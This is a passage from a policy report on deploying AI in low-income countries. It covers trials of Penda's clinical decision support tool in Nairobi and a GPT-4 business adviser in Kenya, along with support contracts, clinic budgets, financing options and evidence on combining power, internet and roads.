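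A commentary on the results, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that there were still no proven solutions for missing electronic records, slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators. Newer models may cope better with dark photographs, but faulty cameras will still need repair.

### Coaching clinicians in Nairobi

Penda's experience gives a better idea of what active coaching can add. The version of the tool that Penda introduced in January 2025 checks the notes in the background, without a clinician having to press a button, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge the alert but may then ignore it.

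*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes how Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. These clinicians received initial training but little further encouragement in the first month. Managers then noticed that clinicians were ignoring many good alerts. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which was 35 to 40 percent whether or not clinicians could see the alerts.

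From March, managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians individually and discussed real cases in which the tool had caught a mistake. Each clinician learned how their record on red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Coaches also asked staff to type their notes during the consultation, because an alert is little use once the patient has collected the medicine. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Mistakes fell too:

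| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction with active coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Each figure compares clinicians who had the tool with those who did not. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month were small enough to be due to chance.

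The improvement may not be due entirely to the coaches, because Penda was also repairing the tool. Its staff watched clinicians at work during the first month and found that answers were arriving too late because so many people were using the system at once. Engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds and changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics did not offer. Clinicians also had more practice by March. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so some of the apparent improvement may be chance.

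The study therefore gives good evidence that the tool and its support together reduced errors, and weaker evidence about how much the coaching contributed. To measure the effect of coaching, Penda would have to give every clinician the same working tool and choose at random who gets a coach.

Technical faults can be dangerous in the meantime. An infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit during the first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but alerts were not reliably visible then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

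Support also takes staff time. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinician who sees 30 patients a day would need about 100 extra minutes each day, so a busy public clinic might not be able to follow Penda's example without more staff.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether patients recovered better when clinicians used the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found no significant effect. They had designed the trial to detect a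 halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Expert reviewers found that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and chose more suitable diagnoses and treatments. Reviewers considered about 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases and partly in another 57.3 percent.

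The trial added no incentives to use the tool, but this does not prove that coaching would have changed the disappointing result. The earlier study, which included coaching, also found no significant difference in how patients felt. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

Results from 2024 suggest that local leadership matters. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that by September, clinicians used the tool in 81 percent of consultations at one clinic and 41 percent at another, although both had the same software and parent company. The clinics may have had different patients, but a manager should find out what the clinic with higher use does before paying for more training everywhere.

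### A business adviser that helped only some owners

Coaching at Penda mostly encouraged people to take more of the tool's advice, whereas small business owners in Kenya may have needed help to rely less on theirs. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested the GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp by giving access to half of a group of 640 owners. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

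The researchers could not detect an average effect of the adviser on revenue or profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If half of a group gains 15 percent and half loses 10 percent, the average gain is 2.5 percent, which is easy to mistake for no effect. A support team should therefore check results separately for people who start out struggling.

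Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, which supports the World Bank's explanation that the stronger owners chose better among the suggestions. Because the researchers assigned access at random, the results are strong evidence that the same tool can help some users and harm others. They are only weak evidence about support, because nobody tested whether a human coach would have protected the weaker owners. A programme could test this cheaply by having a coach call struggling owners once a month and ask them to try a suggestion on one product for a week before changing the whole business.

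### What to put in a support contract

A contract should describe a working service, since a supplier can deliver every item listed and still leave a clinic with a tool nobody can use. The figures below are a starting point for negotiation, and buyers may need to accept slower repairs at remote sites.

| Term | A workable version | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | A person answers within an hour, and the tool works again within three working days | The supplier counts an automatic email as a response |
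| Share of time working | 98 percent of opening hours each month, measured at each site | A good average hides sites where the tool never works |
| Local repair | A technician and common parts within a day's travel, and a loan device for longer repairs | Devices spend months in the capital or abroad |
| Access to logs | The buyer can see use, faults and a sample of answers, without patients' names | Only the supplier can tell whether the tool works |
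| Right to change supplier | The buyer owns its data, instructions to the model, settings and test cases, and can export them in a standard format | Switching means starting again |
| Handover | Named public employees work beside the supplier for six months, then run the service for a month while the supplier stands by | The skills leave with the supplier |

The amount of failure a contract allows depends on how it defines working time. A clinic open ten hours a day, 26 days a month, has 260 opening hours, so a 98 percent target allows about five hours of failure. If the contract counts all 720 hours in the month, it allows 14 hours, all of which could fall while patients are waiting. Averages across sites can also mislead. If the tool works perfectly at 57 of 60 clinics and never works at the other three, the average is 95 percent.

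The supplier should not have to pay for a power cut it did not cause, so the logs need to record whether a failure came from the device, the electricity, the network or the AI service. Otherwise, each company will blame another. Holding back part of a monthly fee is also easier than collecting a fine from a small firm that has already spent what it was paid.

Logs made Penda's coaching possible because managers could review more than 8,000 of the model's responses a day, along with what clinicians did next. Penda also ran the tool silently for some clinicians, who could not see its alerts, so that it could compare them with clinicians who could. Before a model update, a health ministry could similarly run the new model silently beside the old one for a week. However, logs can reveal patients' identities. Penda trained clinicians to leave names out of their notes, but about 5 notes in 10,000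 still contained something that might identify a person, and staff had to remove it.

The right to change supplier does little good if it covers only the AI model. Penda designed its tool so that it could swap one model for another, and Agweyu and colleagues have published the tool's instructions to the model. But the record system that sends the notes and displays the alerts belongs to another company, EasyClinic. Replacing the model might take days, while replacing the record system could mean moving years of patient files and retraining all the staff. A buyer should therefore require the record company to connect to other AI services at a stated price. The buyer should also ask for several months' notice before a provider withdraws a model, because reviewers need time to test the replacement.

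A ministry can take over technical support only if it has a post for someone to do the work. In Nepal, the government had no official posts for repair technicians in 15-bed hospitals, and most of the hospitals that had a technician relied on outside donors to pay the salary. If a ministry has not created the post by the time the support contract ends, training its staff will probably achieve little. The support budget also has to cover the technician's salary, along with parts and travel.

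### Supplier, government or local contractor?

Suppliers are best placed to repair their own software and can fix a fault for every clinic at once, but they are less suited to replacing a cracked screen 300 kilometres from their office. Buyers who leave everything to the supplier also depend on it to report its own failures. Some of the evidence on Penda's tool has this weakness, because OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the 2025 study and helped analyse it. The later trial used an independent panel of Kenyan physicians.

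Government staff can serve places that no company finds profitable, and their knowledge remains available when a contract ends. But many governments have too few. Wainaina and colleagues found that the typical hospital in Malawi had one biomedical engineer and one technician, and that in most of the four countries studied, the typical hospital had no technician on site at night or at weekends. Health ministries employed most of the technicians, but hospitals usually had to pay for parts out of their own revenue, so a technician may lack the parts to repair a device. *Evaluating a computerized maintenance management system in a low resource setting* adds that very few health ministries have an accurate list of their equipment, which makes it hard to order the right parts.

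A local contractor can often arrive sooner than either, and a phone repair shop already knows how to replace batteries and screens. But the shop may not be able to diagnose a fault in the record system, and it should not judge whether medical advice is correct. Hiring a contractor also does not guarantee a fast repair. Nepal's central repair service used outside contractors and was still slow, so distance and contract terms probably mattered more than who employed the technicians.

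Most districts would do best to divide the work. A nearby technician, publicly employed or contracted, can handle installation, routine checks and simple repairs. The supplier can maintain the software and answer questions that the help line cannot. Experienced public clinicians or teachers should check the AI's answers, because they know the local rules and have no reason to hide mistakes. They are also well placed to coach other staff, as Penda's own managers and clinicians did.

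One organisation needs to run a help line that users can call first, whatever the fault. If a nurse has to work out whether to ring the network operator, the tablet supplier or the AI company, she may stop using the tool. A ministry with capable district staff can run the help line itself. Otherwise, it could pay a local firm to do so for two or three years while it creates the posts and trains staff to take over.

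## Working out the full cost and arranging the finance

Many of the costs of an AI tool, such as a technician's monthly salary, continue long after a donor has paid for the tablets, so a buyer who compares only purchase prices will underestimate what the tool costs. Adding up the costs over five years gives a better estimate and shows which ones a grant or loan could cover and which ones someone will need to budget for every year.

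### A five-year budget for one clinic

A small rural clinic without grid power that sees 40 patients a day, 250 days a year, would handle 10,000 visits a year. It would need electricity for lights, a vaccine refrigerator, four tablets and a satellite connection. Sustainable Energy for All's *Powering Healthcare* (2022), a study of Nigerian clinics, put the average installed cost of solar panels with batteries at $6 a watt, so a 1,400-watt system would cost $8,400.

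| Item | Purchase | Each year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and battery | $8,400 | $200 | $6 a watt, then cleaning, checks and security |
| Four tablets | $800 | | $200 each |
| Satellite connection | $400 | $600 | A terminal, then $50 a month |
| AI fees | | $100 | 1 cent a visit |
| Training | $400 | $300 | Sessions before launch, then refreshers and new staff |
| Technical support | | $400 | A share of a district technician, a help line and checks of the AI's answers |
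| Replacement fund | | $800 | A $3,000 battery every six years, tablets and terminal every four |
| Total | $10,000 | $2,400 | |

Only the solar price comes from a survey of real projects. The other figures are rough assumptions, and a clinic should replace them with local quotes. Where a cheaper connection is available, for instance, it might cost closer to the $342 a year that Kyrgyz schools pay.

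Over five years the clinic spends $10,000 on purchases and $12,000 on recurrent costs, a total of $22,000. That is 44 cents a visit, of which 24 cents is recurrent. A clinic with a quarter as many patients would pay about $1.73 a visit, because only the AI fees fall with the number of patients. A school with the same costs would spend $11 per pupil a year if it had 400 pupils and $44 if it had 100.

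AI fees make up about 2 percent of the total, so a cheaper model would save the clinic very little. Much of the rest would be worth buying even without AI. The tablets, connection, training, support and AI fees would cost about 20 cents a visit if the clinic already had solar power.

The budget leaves out staff time, which could cost more than anything else in the yearly column. At Penda, visits took 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. At 10,000 visits a year, that is about 567 extra hours, or $1,700 for a clinician who earns $3 an hour.

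Larger systems cost much more. Gavi has committed about $28 million to its solar pilot in four countries, or about $22,000 for each of the 1,277 health facilities. That pays for 5 to 8 kilowatts of panels and for refrigeration equipment. At the Nigerian price of $6 a watt, the solar systems alone would cost $30,000 to $48,000 each. Cheaper panels and bulk buying may explain some of the difference, or the two figures may cover different things. Sustainable Energy for All also estimated that powering 10,000 Nigerian clinics and keeping the systems running for 15 years would cost $525 million, or $3,500 per clinic a year.

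### What interest and exchange rates add

If the clinic borrows the $10,000, it has to pay interest as well. The yearly payment on a loan with equal instalments is

payment = amount × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years.

| Loan of $10,000 | Yearly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% over 5 years | $2,310 | $1,549 |
| 15% over 5 years | $2,983 | $4,916 |
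| 15% over 10 years | $1,993 | $9,925 |

On a five-year loan, the higher rate adds $673 a year to the clinic's payments. That is more than its annual internet bill, and about two thirds of what it spends on internet and technical support together. Stretching the 15 percent loan over ten years lowers the annual payments but doubles the total interest, and the clinic would still be paying for its first battery after that battery had worn out.

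The interest rate can also change which equipment looks cheapest. Suppose a diesel generator would cost the clinic $2,800 a year, mostly for fuel. Solar power is cheaper if the clinic can borrow at 5 percent and more expensive if it has to pay 15 percent, at least until it has repaid the loan. Borrowers in poor countries often face high interest rates because lenders worry about inflation, default and political trouble. High rates especially raise the cost of solar panels and fibre, because most of the spending on them comes at the start.

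Satellite companies and AI providers often set their prices in dollars, so the clinic's costs rise when the local currency falls. The clinic pays them $700 a year, which is 70,000 shillings at 100 shillings to the dollar. If the shilling then loses 30 percent of its value, the same bill costs 100,000 shillings, an increase of 43 percent. The Nigerian naira lost about two thirds of its value against the dollar between mid-2023 and early 2024, which roughly tripled the local cost of anything priced in dollars.

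A dollar loan adds to the danger. Suppose the clinic can borrow dollars at 5 percent or shillings at 15 percent. The dollar loan is cheaper only if the dollar rises against the shilling by less than about 9.5 percent a year (1.15 ÷ 1.05). A clinic whose income is all in shillings might reasonably choose the shilling loan despite its higher rate, because it knows what the payments will be. It could also ask suppliers for a price in shillings, although they will probably charge extra for taking on the currency risk.

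### Why a power plant can repay a lender

Strictly, project finance is lending that a project repays from its own revenue. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim its assets but not the other property of the companies that own it. People in development work often use the term for any arrangement that pays for a project, which leaves unclear where the repayments will come from.

The Lake Turkana wind farm in northern Kenya shows how such a deal works. The 310-megawatt plant cost about €620 million, and its lenders included the African Development Bank and the European Investment Bank. Kenya Power, the national electricity distributor, agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years at about 7.5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. If the turbines average half their capacity, they earn

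310,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.5 × €0.075 = about €102 million a year

If lenders provided three quarters of the cost for 15 years at 7 percent interest, the yearly payment would be about €51 million. The plant could therefore earn much less than expected and still pay its debts.

The lenders were willing to rely on this revenue partly because the contract moved several risks to Kenya. The price is in euros, so Kenya Power pays more shillings when the shilling falls. The government was also responsible for the transmission line. The turbines were ready in 2017 but the line was not finished until September 2018, so Kenya had to compensate the company for electricity it could have supplied in the meantime. A €20 million guarantee from the African Development Bank's fund for poorer countries covered part of the risk of such a delay. In 2012, the World Bank had pulled out of a plan to provide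 a guarantee because it feared that Kenya would have to pay for power it could not use.

A school's internet connection brings in no comparable revenue. Pupils may learn more and earn more as adults, but none of that money reaches the school in time to pay a lender. A bank also gains little by repossessing a used satellite terminal. The education ministry has to make the repayments, so the bank will look mainly at whether the ministry pays its bills.

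A ministry can attract lenders by signing one long-term contract for internet service at hundreds of schools, because the provider can then borrow against the ministry's payments. The provider may also be able to sell internet access to nearby homes and shops. But if the ministry falls behind on its payments, the provider may be unable to repay its loan, even when every connection works.

### Who bears the risk

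The main financial instruments differ in who loses money when something goes wrong.

| Instrument | How it works | Who bears the main risk | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A donor or government gives money that nobody repays | The donor, and then whoever has to pay the running costs | Clinics, schools, training and early trials |
| Concessional loan | A development bank lends at low interest, often for decades | Taxpayers, who repay the loan even if the project fails | Power lines and national fibre networks |
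| Project finance | The project repays lenders from its own revenue | Lenders and owners, except for risks that a contract gives to others | Power plants, undersea cables and data centres with signed customers |
| Blended finance | Public or charitable money accepts lower returns or takes the first losses | The public or charitable funder, then private investors | Mini-grids and rural networks that earn some revenue |
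| Guarantee | A third party covers losses from stated events | The guarantor for those events, and the lender for everything else | Sound projects that one particular risk is holding back |
| Results-based finance | A funder pays after someone has verified the result | The supplier, who has to spend money first | Connections and services that are easy to measure |
| Pooled purchasing | Several buyers negotiate one contract | All the buyers, if they choose a bad supplier | Internet service, devices, batteries and cloud computing |

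A concessional loan is, in effect, partly a grant. If the market rate is 15 percent and a development bank charges the clinic 5 percent on its $10,000 loan, the bank gives up about $2,260 in today's money. With blended finance, a donor could instead give the clinic that $2,260 and let it borrow the other $7,740 from an ordinary bank at 15 percent. The clinic pays $2,310 a year either way. Blended finance brings in private money, but the subsidy is just as large.

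Guarantees work best when lenders are worried about a specific risk. If a guarantee persuaded the bank to charge the clinic 10 percent instead of 15, the annual payment would fall from $2,983 to $2,638, saving $345 before the guarantor's fee. A guarantee costs the guarantor little in most years, which can tempt a government to issue too many. If it guarantees ten loans of $20 million each and a recession causes three of them to fail, it could owe $60 million when its budget is already strained.

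Results-based finance protects the funder from paying for connections that never work, but small suppliers may not be able to wait for the money. A company that borrows $2,000 at 20 percent a year to connect a school, and waits a year for payment, would owe $400 in interest. If the funder pays part of the cost at the start and the rest after checking the service, more local firms can afford to bid.

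Pooled purchasing lowers the price but doesn't provide money, so it can be combined with any of the other financing options. Bulk contracts for schools in Botswana and Kyrgyzstan cut the price per megabit per second by much more than most clinics could alone.

### Public support and insurance against war

Schindler and colleagues report that even in the infrastructure sectors of sub-Saharan Africa that have attracted the most private participation, about half of all projects relied on public support. This was usually cofinancing, in which a public body puts up part of the money, or a guarantee. The researchers expect AI infrastructure to need similar support.

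Fewer than half the projects may have depended on support, since some companies will accept a subsidy they do not need. However, the figure leaves out projects that never found investors, and it covers the sectors that investors like best. Connections for remote clinics would probably need public money much more often. Investors also worry about being unable to sell their stake later, and a government can do little about that by subsidising a single project.

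Political risk insurance covers a narrower set of risks, typically losses from war, a government seizing property or breaking a contract, and rules that stop investors moving money out of the country. The World Bank says that data centres, broadband networks and power plants are especially exposed because they cost a great deal to build, take many years to pay for themselves and stay in one place. They have also become military targets. After drones hit cloud facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, insurers and investors began to reassess standard policies, which exclude losses from war.

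Public insurers can cover some risks that private insurers refuse. The World Bank reports that cover for war and civil disturbance made up 75 percent of the political risk insurance that multilateral bodies issued in fragile and conflict-affected places between 2010 and 2021. In Ukraine, several development banks offered insurance and guarantees together, which allowed foreign companies to keep investing during the war.

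This insurance would not normally compensate a data centre's owner for a lack of customers or a fall in the currency, so it does not make a bad project profitable. Customers would also have to cover the premium through higher prices. Insuring a $20 million investment at 1 percent would cost $200,000 a year.

### Can indebted governments afford an AI policy?

Many of the governments that could provide public support are already heavily in debt. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that high public debt leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policies, such as subsidies and other measures to build a domestic AI industry. It recommends that governments help businesses use existing AI, mainly by governing better. In *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, Sirimanne and Tesfachew write that wages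 and debt payments absorb up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies. They similarly advise these countries to use the frontier models that are already available.

A government in that position with a budget of $1 billion has $200 million left for medicines, textbooks, roads and everything else. If it borrowed $100 million for a data centre over ten years at 10 percent, the yearly payment of $16 million would take 8 percent of that $200 million.

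The Center for Global Development also warns that governments often measure the full budget cost of AI policies poorly. Tax breaks and cheap electricity, for example, may never appear as spending. Uzbekistan offers both to AI investors, and India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers. If a government sells power to a 50-megawatt data centre for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour less than it costs to supply, it gives away about $13 million a year.

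Supporters of public investment reply that refusing to spend also does harm. *AI, Innovation and the Public Good*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls strategic public investment in AI research essential to making independent technological progress and relying less on big technology companies' infrastructure. Sirimanne and Tesfachew themselves note that the United States, the European Union and China introduced almost half of the more than 2,500 industrial policy measures adopted worldwide in 2023, so poorer countries are being asked to leave the market to rivals that do intervene. Segal-Knowles (2026), in a Fortune commentary about debt in general, argues that indebted countries need coordinated financing that lets them invest and grow, not just enough support to keep paying creditors.

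Borrowing to invest can make sense even for an indebted government, but the returns have to reach the treasury. In a $10 billion economy, the IMF team's best case of 4 percent extra GDP would be worth $400 million a year by the end of the decade. If the government collects 15 percent of that in tax, it gains $60 million a year. Under current conditions, GDP would rise by only 0.4 percent. The extra tax would then be $6 million, less than the $16 million payment on the data centre. The best case also depends mainly on people and firms using AI, which they can do with rented computing.

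The debt argument is therefore strong against large subsidies for data centres and national frontier models, but much weaker against electricity and internet access, which have many other uses, or against cheap research such as collecting recordings in local languages. Those investments still add to the debt if the government borrows for them, so it has to weigh their benefits against those of clinics and roads.

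### When nobody pays for upkeep

Donated solar systems often fail, in Malawi and elsewhere, because nobody has budgeted for upkeep. Batteries need replacing every four to ten years, according to an expert quoted in Devex's *Solar holds promise for remote health facilities but key gaps remain*. ESMAP reports that inspectors in Ethiopia visited 22 public institutions with systems between five and ten years old and found that 10 were partly or completely out of order. It also reports on a programme in Uganda that equipped more than 1,700 schools, health centres and water facilities in its first two phases. By 2022, about half of the first-phase systems at schools and health centres no longer worked, nor did 30 percent of those from the second phase. Old or faulty batteries caused 85 percent of the failures.

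Donors have their own reasons to neglect upkeep. They usually have to spend their money before the project ends, and they often judge success by the number of systems installed. When one system fails, another donor may install a new one instead of repairing it. ESMAP found 396 separate solar systems at 73 Malawian health centres, an average of more than five each.

ESMAP estimates that a site whose systems fail about every four years would pay for three complete installations in ten years and still lack reliable power. For the small clinic, three systems would cost $25,200. One maintained system would cost $15,400 over the ten years, including $200 a year for upkeep and $500 a year towards new batteries. The cheaper option is harder to arrange because a health ministry that may be struggling to pay its nurses has to find $700 every year.

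Some projects have asked ministries to promise the money for maintenance. In the third phase of the Ugandan programme, the World Bank got ministries to agree to budget for maintenance after the first five years, but ESMAP says long-term upkeep remained unresolved. Long maintenance contracts have failed for the same reason. If the ministry has no budget for them, it falls behind on payments and the contractor stops coming.

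Uganda is now trying a different approach at 750 schools and health centres. Private companies install and run the solar systems under ten-year contracts, and the health and education ministries pay them for electricity instead of buying equipment. Remote sensors record whether the power is on. Under the type of contract ESMAP recommends, a company receives the full fee if it meets its targets, part of it if it falls slightly short, and nothing if it does badly. Schools and clinics also have to keep their power use within an agreed limit, so that extra televisions do not ruin the battery.

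A state-owned finance company gives these firms grants and cheap loans to keep their fees down. The ministries pay the fees from protected budget lines agreed with the finance ministry, and the finance company releases some of its money only if the ministries pay on time. Earlier programmes lacked this incentive to keep paying.

Without a subsidy, a service contract can make the yearly bill much larger. A company that borrowed the $8,400 for the small clinic's solar system at 15 percent over ten years would have to charge about $2,370 a year to cover the loan and upkeep, before any profit. A ministry that could not find $700 a year is unlikely to find that much. If a donor pays for the equipment and the ministry pays only for the service, the fee falls to about $700 a year, and the company still earns it only when the power works.

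The evidence for these contracts is still limited. ESMAP illustrates their advantage with a chart in which system performance stays at 90 percent for ten years, but it assumed that figure rather than measuring it. ESMAP accepts that private companies may be unwilling to work in conflict zones, where governments and donors may have to keep buying systems outright. It estimates that, by 2030, annual public funding would have to rise from $120 million to $500 million, and annual private investment from $20 million to $200 million, to pay for enough systems elsewhere.

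Donors can apply the same idea to tablets, internet connections and AI tools without waiting for a national programme. Before buying anything, a donor can ask the ministry to name the budget line that will pay the recurrent costs and to start contributing in the first year. The ministry might pay 20 percent of the small clinic's $2,400 in the first year, 40 percent in the second and the full amount in the fifth. If it misses the first payment of $480, the donor still has time to choose something cheaper.

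## What trials and natural experiments show about complementary investments

Paying for power, an internet connection, devices, training and an AI tool all at once is expensive, so a ministry needs to know whether these investments achieve more together than separately. Most relevant research concerns earlier technologies, such as electricity and laptops, and most researchers have studied one investment at a time.

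### Comparing all four combinations

A full test of whether two investments are complements compares four groups: places with neither investment, places with each one alone, and places with both. If every effect is a gain over the places with neither, then

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

A positive interaction means the two investments are complements. If the interaction is zero, their effects add up. If it is negative, the investments partly substitute for each other, as a generator and a solar system would.

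Suppose researchers divide schools into four groups at random and later give all the pupils the same test.

| | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | |
| Solar power alone | 41 | 1 |
| Tablets with an AI tutor alone | 42 | 2 |
| Both | 48 | 8 |

The interaction is 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 points. Researchers who compared only the schools that had both solar panels and tablets with the schools that had neither would also find a gain of 8 points, but they could not tell whether it came from the panels, the tablets or the combination.

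In the African trials of digital farm advice, yields rose by up to 15 percent with advice alone and by 20 to 30 percent when farmers also had complementary inputs. Because no group received the inputs alone, the trials cannot show whether combining the two raises yields by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the inputs alone would have raised yields by 10 percent, for example, the combined gain may be only that sum.

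Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. A trial that splits 1,000 pupils into two groups compares two averages, each from 500 pupils. Measuring an interaction requires four groups, so the estimate combines four averages, each from 250 pupils, and its margin of error is twice as large. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a trial would need 4,000 pupils to measure the interaction as precisely as a trial of 1,000 could measure a single effect.

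Governments rarely choose at random which towns get a power line, so researchers often rely on natural experiments, which use an accident of timing or place to estimate an investment's effect. Researchers have to assume that places with the investment would otherwise have changed in the same way as places without it.

### Electricity connections

A randomised trial in rural Kenya found little benefit from connecting households to the grid. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, offered connections at randomly chosen prices in 150 communities. Demand fell sharply as the price rose, and households that connected used very little electricity. About 18 months later, the economic and social effects were limited, according to *The social and economic impacts of electrification*, a summary by the IGC, an economics research centre. The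 IGC suggests that waste raised the cost of connections, while red tape, unreliable power and a lack of credit reduced demand.

Lee and colleagues suggest that future programmes may work better if they also supply things that let people do more with electricity. Their trial could not test this because it did not randomly select some of the connected households to also receive an electric pump or a sewing machine.

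In a 2011 study of rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, the economist Taryn Dinkelman found a much larger effect. Power lines are cheaper to build on flat land, so Dinkelman used slope to predict which communities would get electricity. Within about five years, electrification had raised women's employment by roughly 9 percentage points, probably because women spent less time on housework such as gathering firewood. The margin of error was wide, and flat land may help people find work in other ways, such as by making travel easier.

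India's national electrification programme reached more than 400,000 villages, with mixed results. In *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, Burlig and Preonas (2024) compared villages on either side of a population cut-off for eligibility, and also compared changes in villages that got power at different times. The programme expanded access to electricity, but its economic effects were limited after three to five years. They estimate that full electrification cost more than it was worth in small villages but earned a return of 33 percent a year in large ones. Large villages may have had more of the customers, shops and credit that people need to make money from electricity.

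Reliability probably matters too. *Benefits of Electrification and the Role of Reliability* used surveys of the same Indian households in 2005 and 2012. Gaining access to electricity was associated with a 9.6 percent rise in income, compared with 17 percent for gaining access to a reliable supply. This was not a randomised trial, so villages with steady power may have been doing better for other reasons. The four-group test is impossible here because a household cannot have reliable power without having power.

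These studies mostly measured household incomes, spending and jobs, so they are a poor guide to what electricity is worth to a clinic. They do suggest that a ministry should not expect household connections to transform a poor village within two or three years.

### Undersea cables and mobile broadband

Fast undersea internet cables reached many African countries between 2009 and 2012. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) used the cables' arrival as a natural experiment. They compared people living close to the fibre lines on land with people farther away, before and after the cables came. Across 12 countries, they found employment gains of 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the survey. Employment also rose among less educated workers.

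Roodman (2024) casts doubt on those gains in a later reanalysis, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, a comment that shares the original paper's title. He argues that Hjort and Poulsen used the wrong cutoff when they counted people as connected only if they lived within about 560 metres of a fibre line. Most Africans get broadband from mobile towers, which reach much farther, and many of the surveys recorded people's locations only roughly. In one set of surveys, the places classed as connected had worse 3G coverage in 2014 than the others.

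| Version of the analysis | Average gain in employment (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 1.2 to 6.0 |
| With corrected data and locations | 2.6 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| With a wider definition of "close" as well | 0.4 to 0.5 | −1.0 to 1.9 |

In an area with a million adults, the original estimate would mean 36,000 more people in work, while a 0.5-point increase would mean 5,000. The range in the last row includes both zero and a useful gain, so the reanalysis does not rule out that fast internet creates jobs, but a finance minister should not budget for the original figure.

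Research on mobile broadband in Nigeria is more encouraging. *Digital technologies could help create the jobs Africa needs* (Blimpo 2023) cites a 2020 World Bank study by Bahia and others, which combined three rounds of a national household survey with records of where operators had built 3G and 4G networks. After at least a year of coverage, households consumed about 6 percent more, and the share in extreme poverty was about 4 percentage points lower. Following the same households over time removes fixed differences between places, such as distance from Lagos. But operators have good reason to build first where they expect incomes to rise, so faster growth in those places could explain part of the gains.

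### Laptops in Peru

Peru gave rural pupils laptops through One Laptop per Child, an international project that supplied cheap laptops to schools in poorer countries. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 primary schools in a randomised trial. After 15 months, schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, up from 0.12. Pupils used computers much more, but their mathematics and language scores did not improve.

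Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) examined ten years of records from 531 schools because laptops might have needed longer to make a difference. *Laptops in the Long Run* reports no significant effect on school performance, finishing primary or secondary school, or going to university. It found some evidence that pupils with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. These pupils became better at using computers, but teachers made little use of the laptops in lessons, even after some training.

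*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a summary of the follow-up by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that technology has often raised scores in developing countries when combined with extra lesson time and guided learning. The trial compared schools with and without laptops, so it cannot show whether guided lessons would have made the laptops worth buying. But it is strong evidence against buying devices and relying on teachers to work out how to use them.

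### Roads and electricity together

One of the best tests of combining infrastructure investments comes from India. Between 2005 and 2014, separate government programmes built rural roads, power lines and mobile towers, so some villages got a road first, some got electricity first, and some ended up with both. Vanden Eynde and Wren-Lewis (2023), in *Complementarities in Infrastructure*, used satellite images to estimate how much farmers planted in the dry season. Planting rose significantly in villages with both a road and electricity, but not in villages with only one.

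A likely reason is that a farmer needs a pump to water a dry-season crop and a road to take it to market. *Should roads and electricity infrastructure be built together?* (Vanden Eynde and Wren-Lewis, 2026) reports no such pattern in the main growing season, when irrigation matters less. It also reports that households acquired significantly more assets only where the village had both a road and electricity.

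Burlig and Preonas studied the same electrification programme, so villages with a road may have done better than their disappointing average. Officials did not assign roads and power lines at random, though. If they sent both to villages that were already improving, the combination would look more effective than it was. Vanden Eynde and Wren-Lewis checked for this in several ways, such as comparing villages within the same district and year, and the result held.

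Researchers found no consistent sign that mobile towers complemented either roads or electricity, so planners should not assume that any two kinds of infrastructure reinforce each other. But these towers mainly brought basic phone service, and a fast connection for an AI tool might depend more on electricity.

In Ethiopia, the road network quadrupled and the electricity grid doubled in length over about two decades. Moneke (2019), in *Can Big Push Infrastructure Unlock Development?*, looked for chance features of geography that determined which districts got roads or electricity. Some districts lay on a straight line between a new hydroelectric dam and the capital, and others lay near roads that Italy had planned when it occupied the country in the 1930s. Districts that got only a road gained jobs in services but lost them in manufacturing, perhaps because cheaper goods could come in from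 elsewhere. Manufacturing recovered in districts that also got electricity.

Moneke then used an economic model to estimate the effect on people's welfare across the country. Roads and electricity together raised it by at least 11 percent, while roads alone would have raised it by 2 percent and electricity alone by 0.7 percent. The interaction is therefore at least

11 − 2 − 0.7 = 8.3 percentage points

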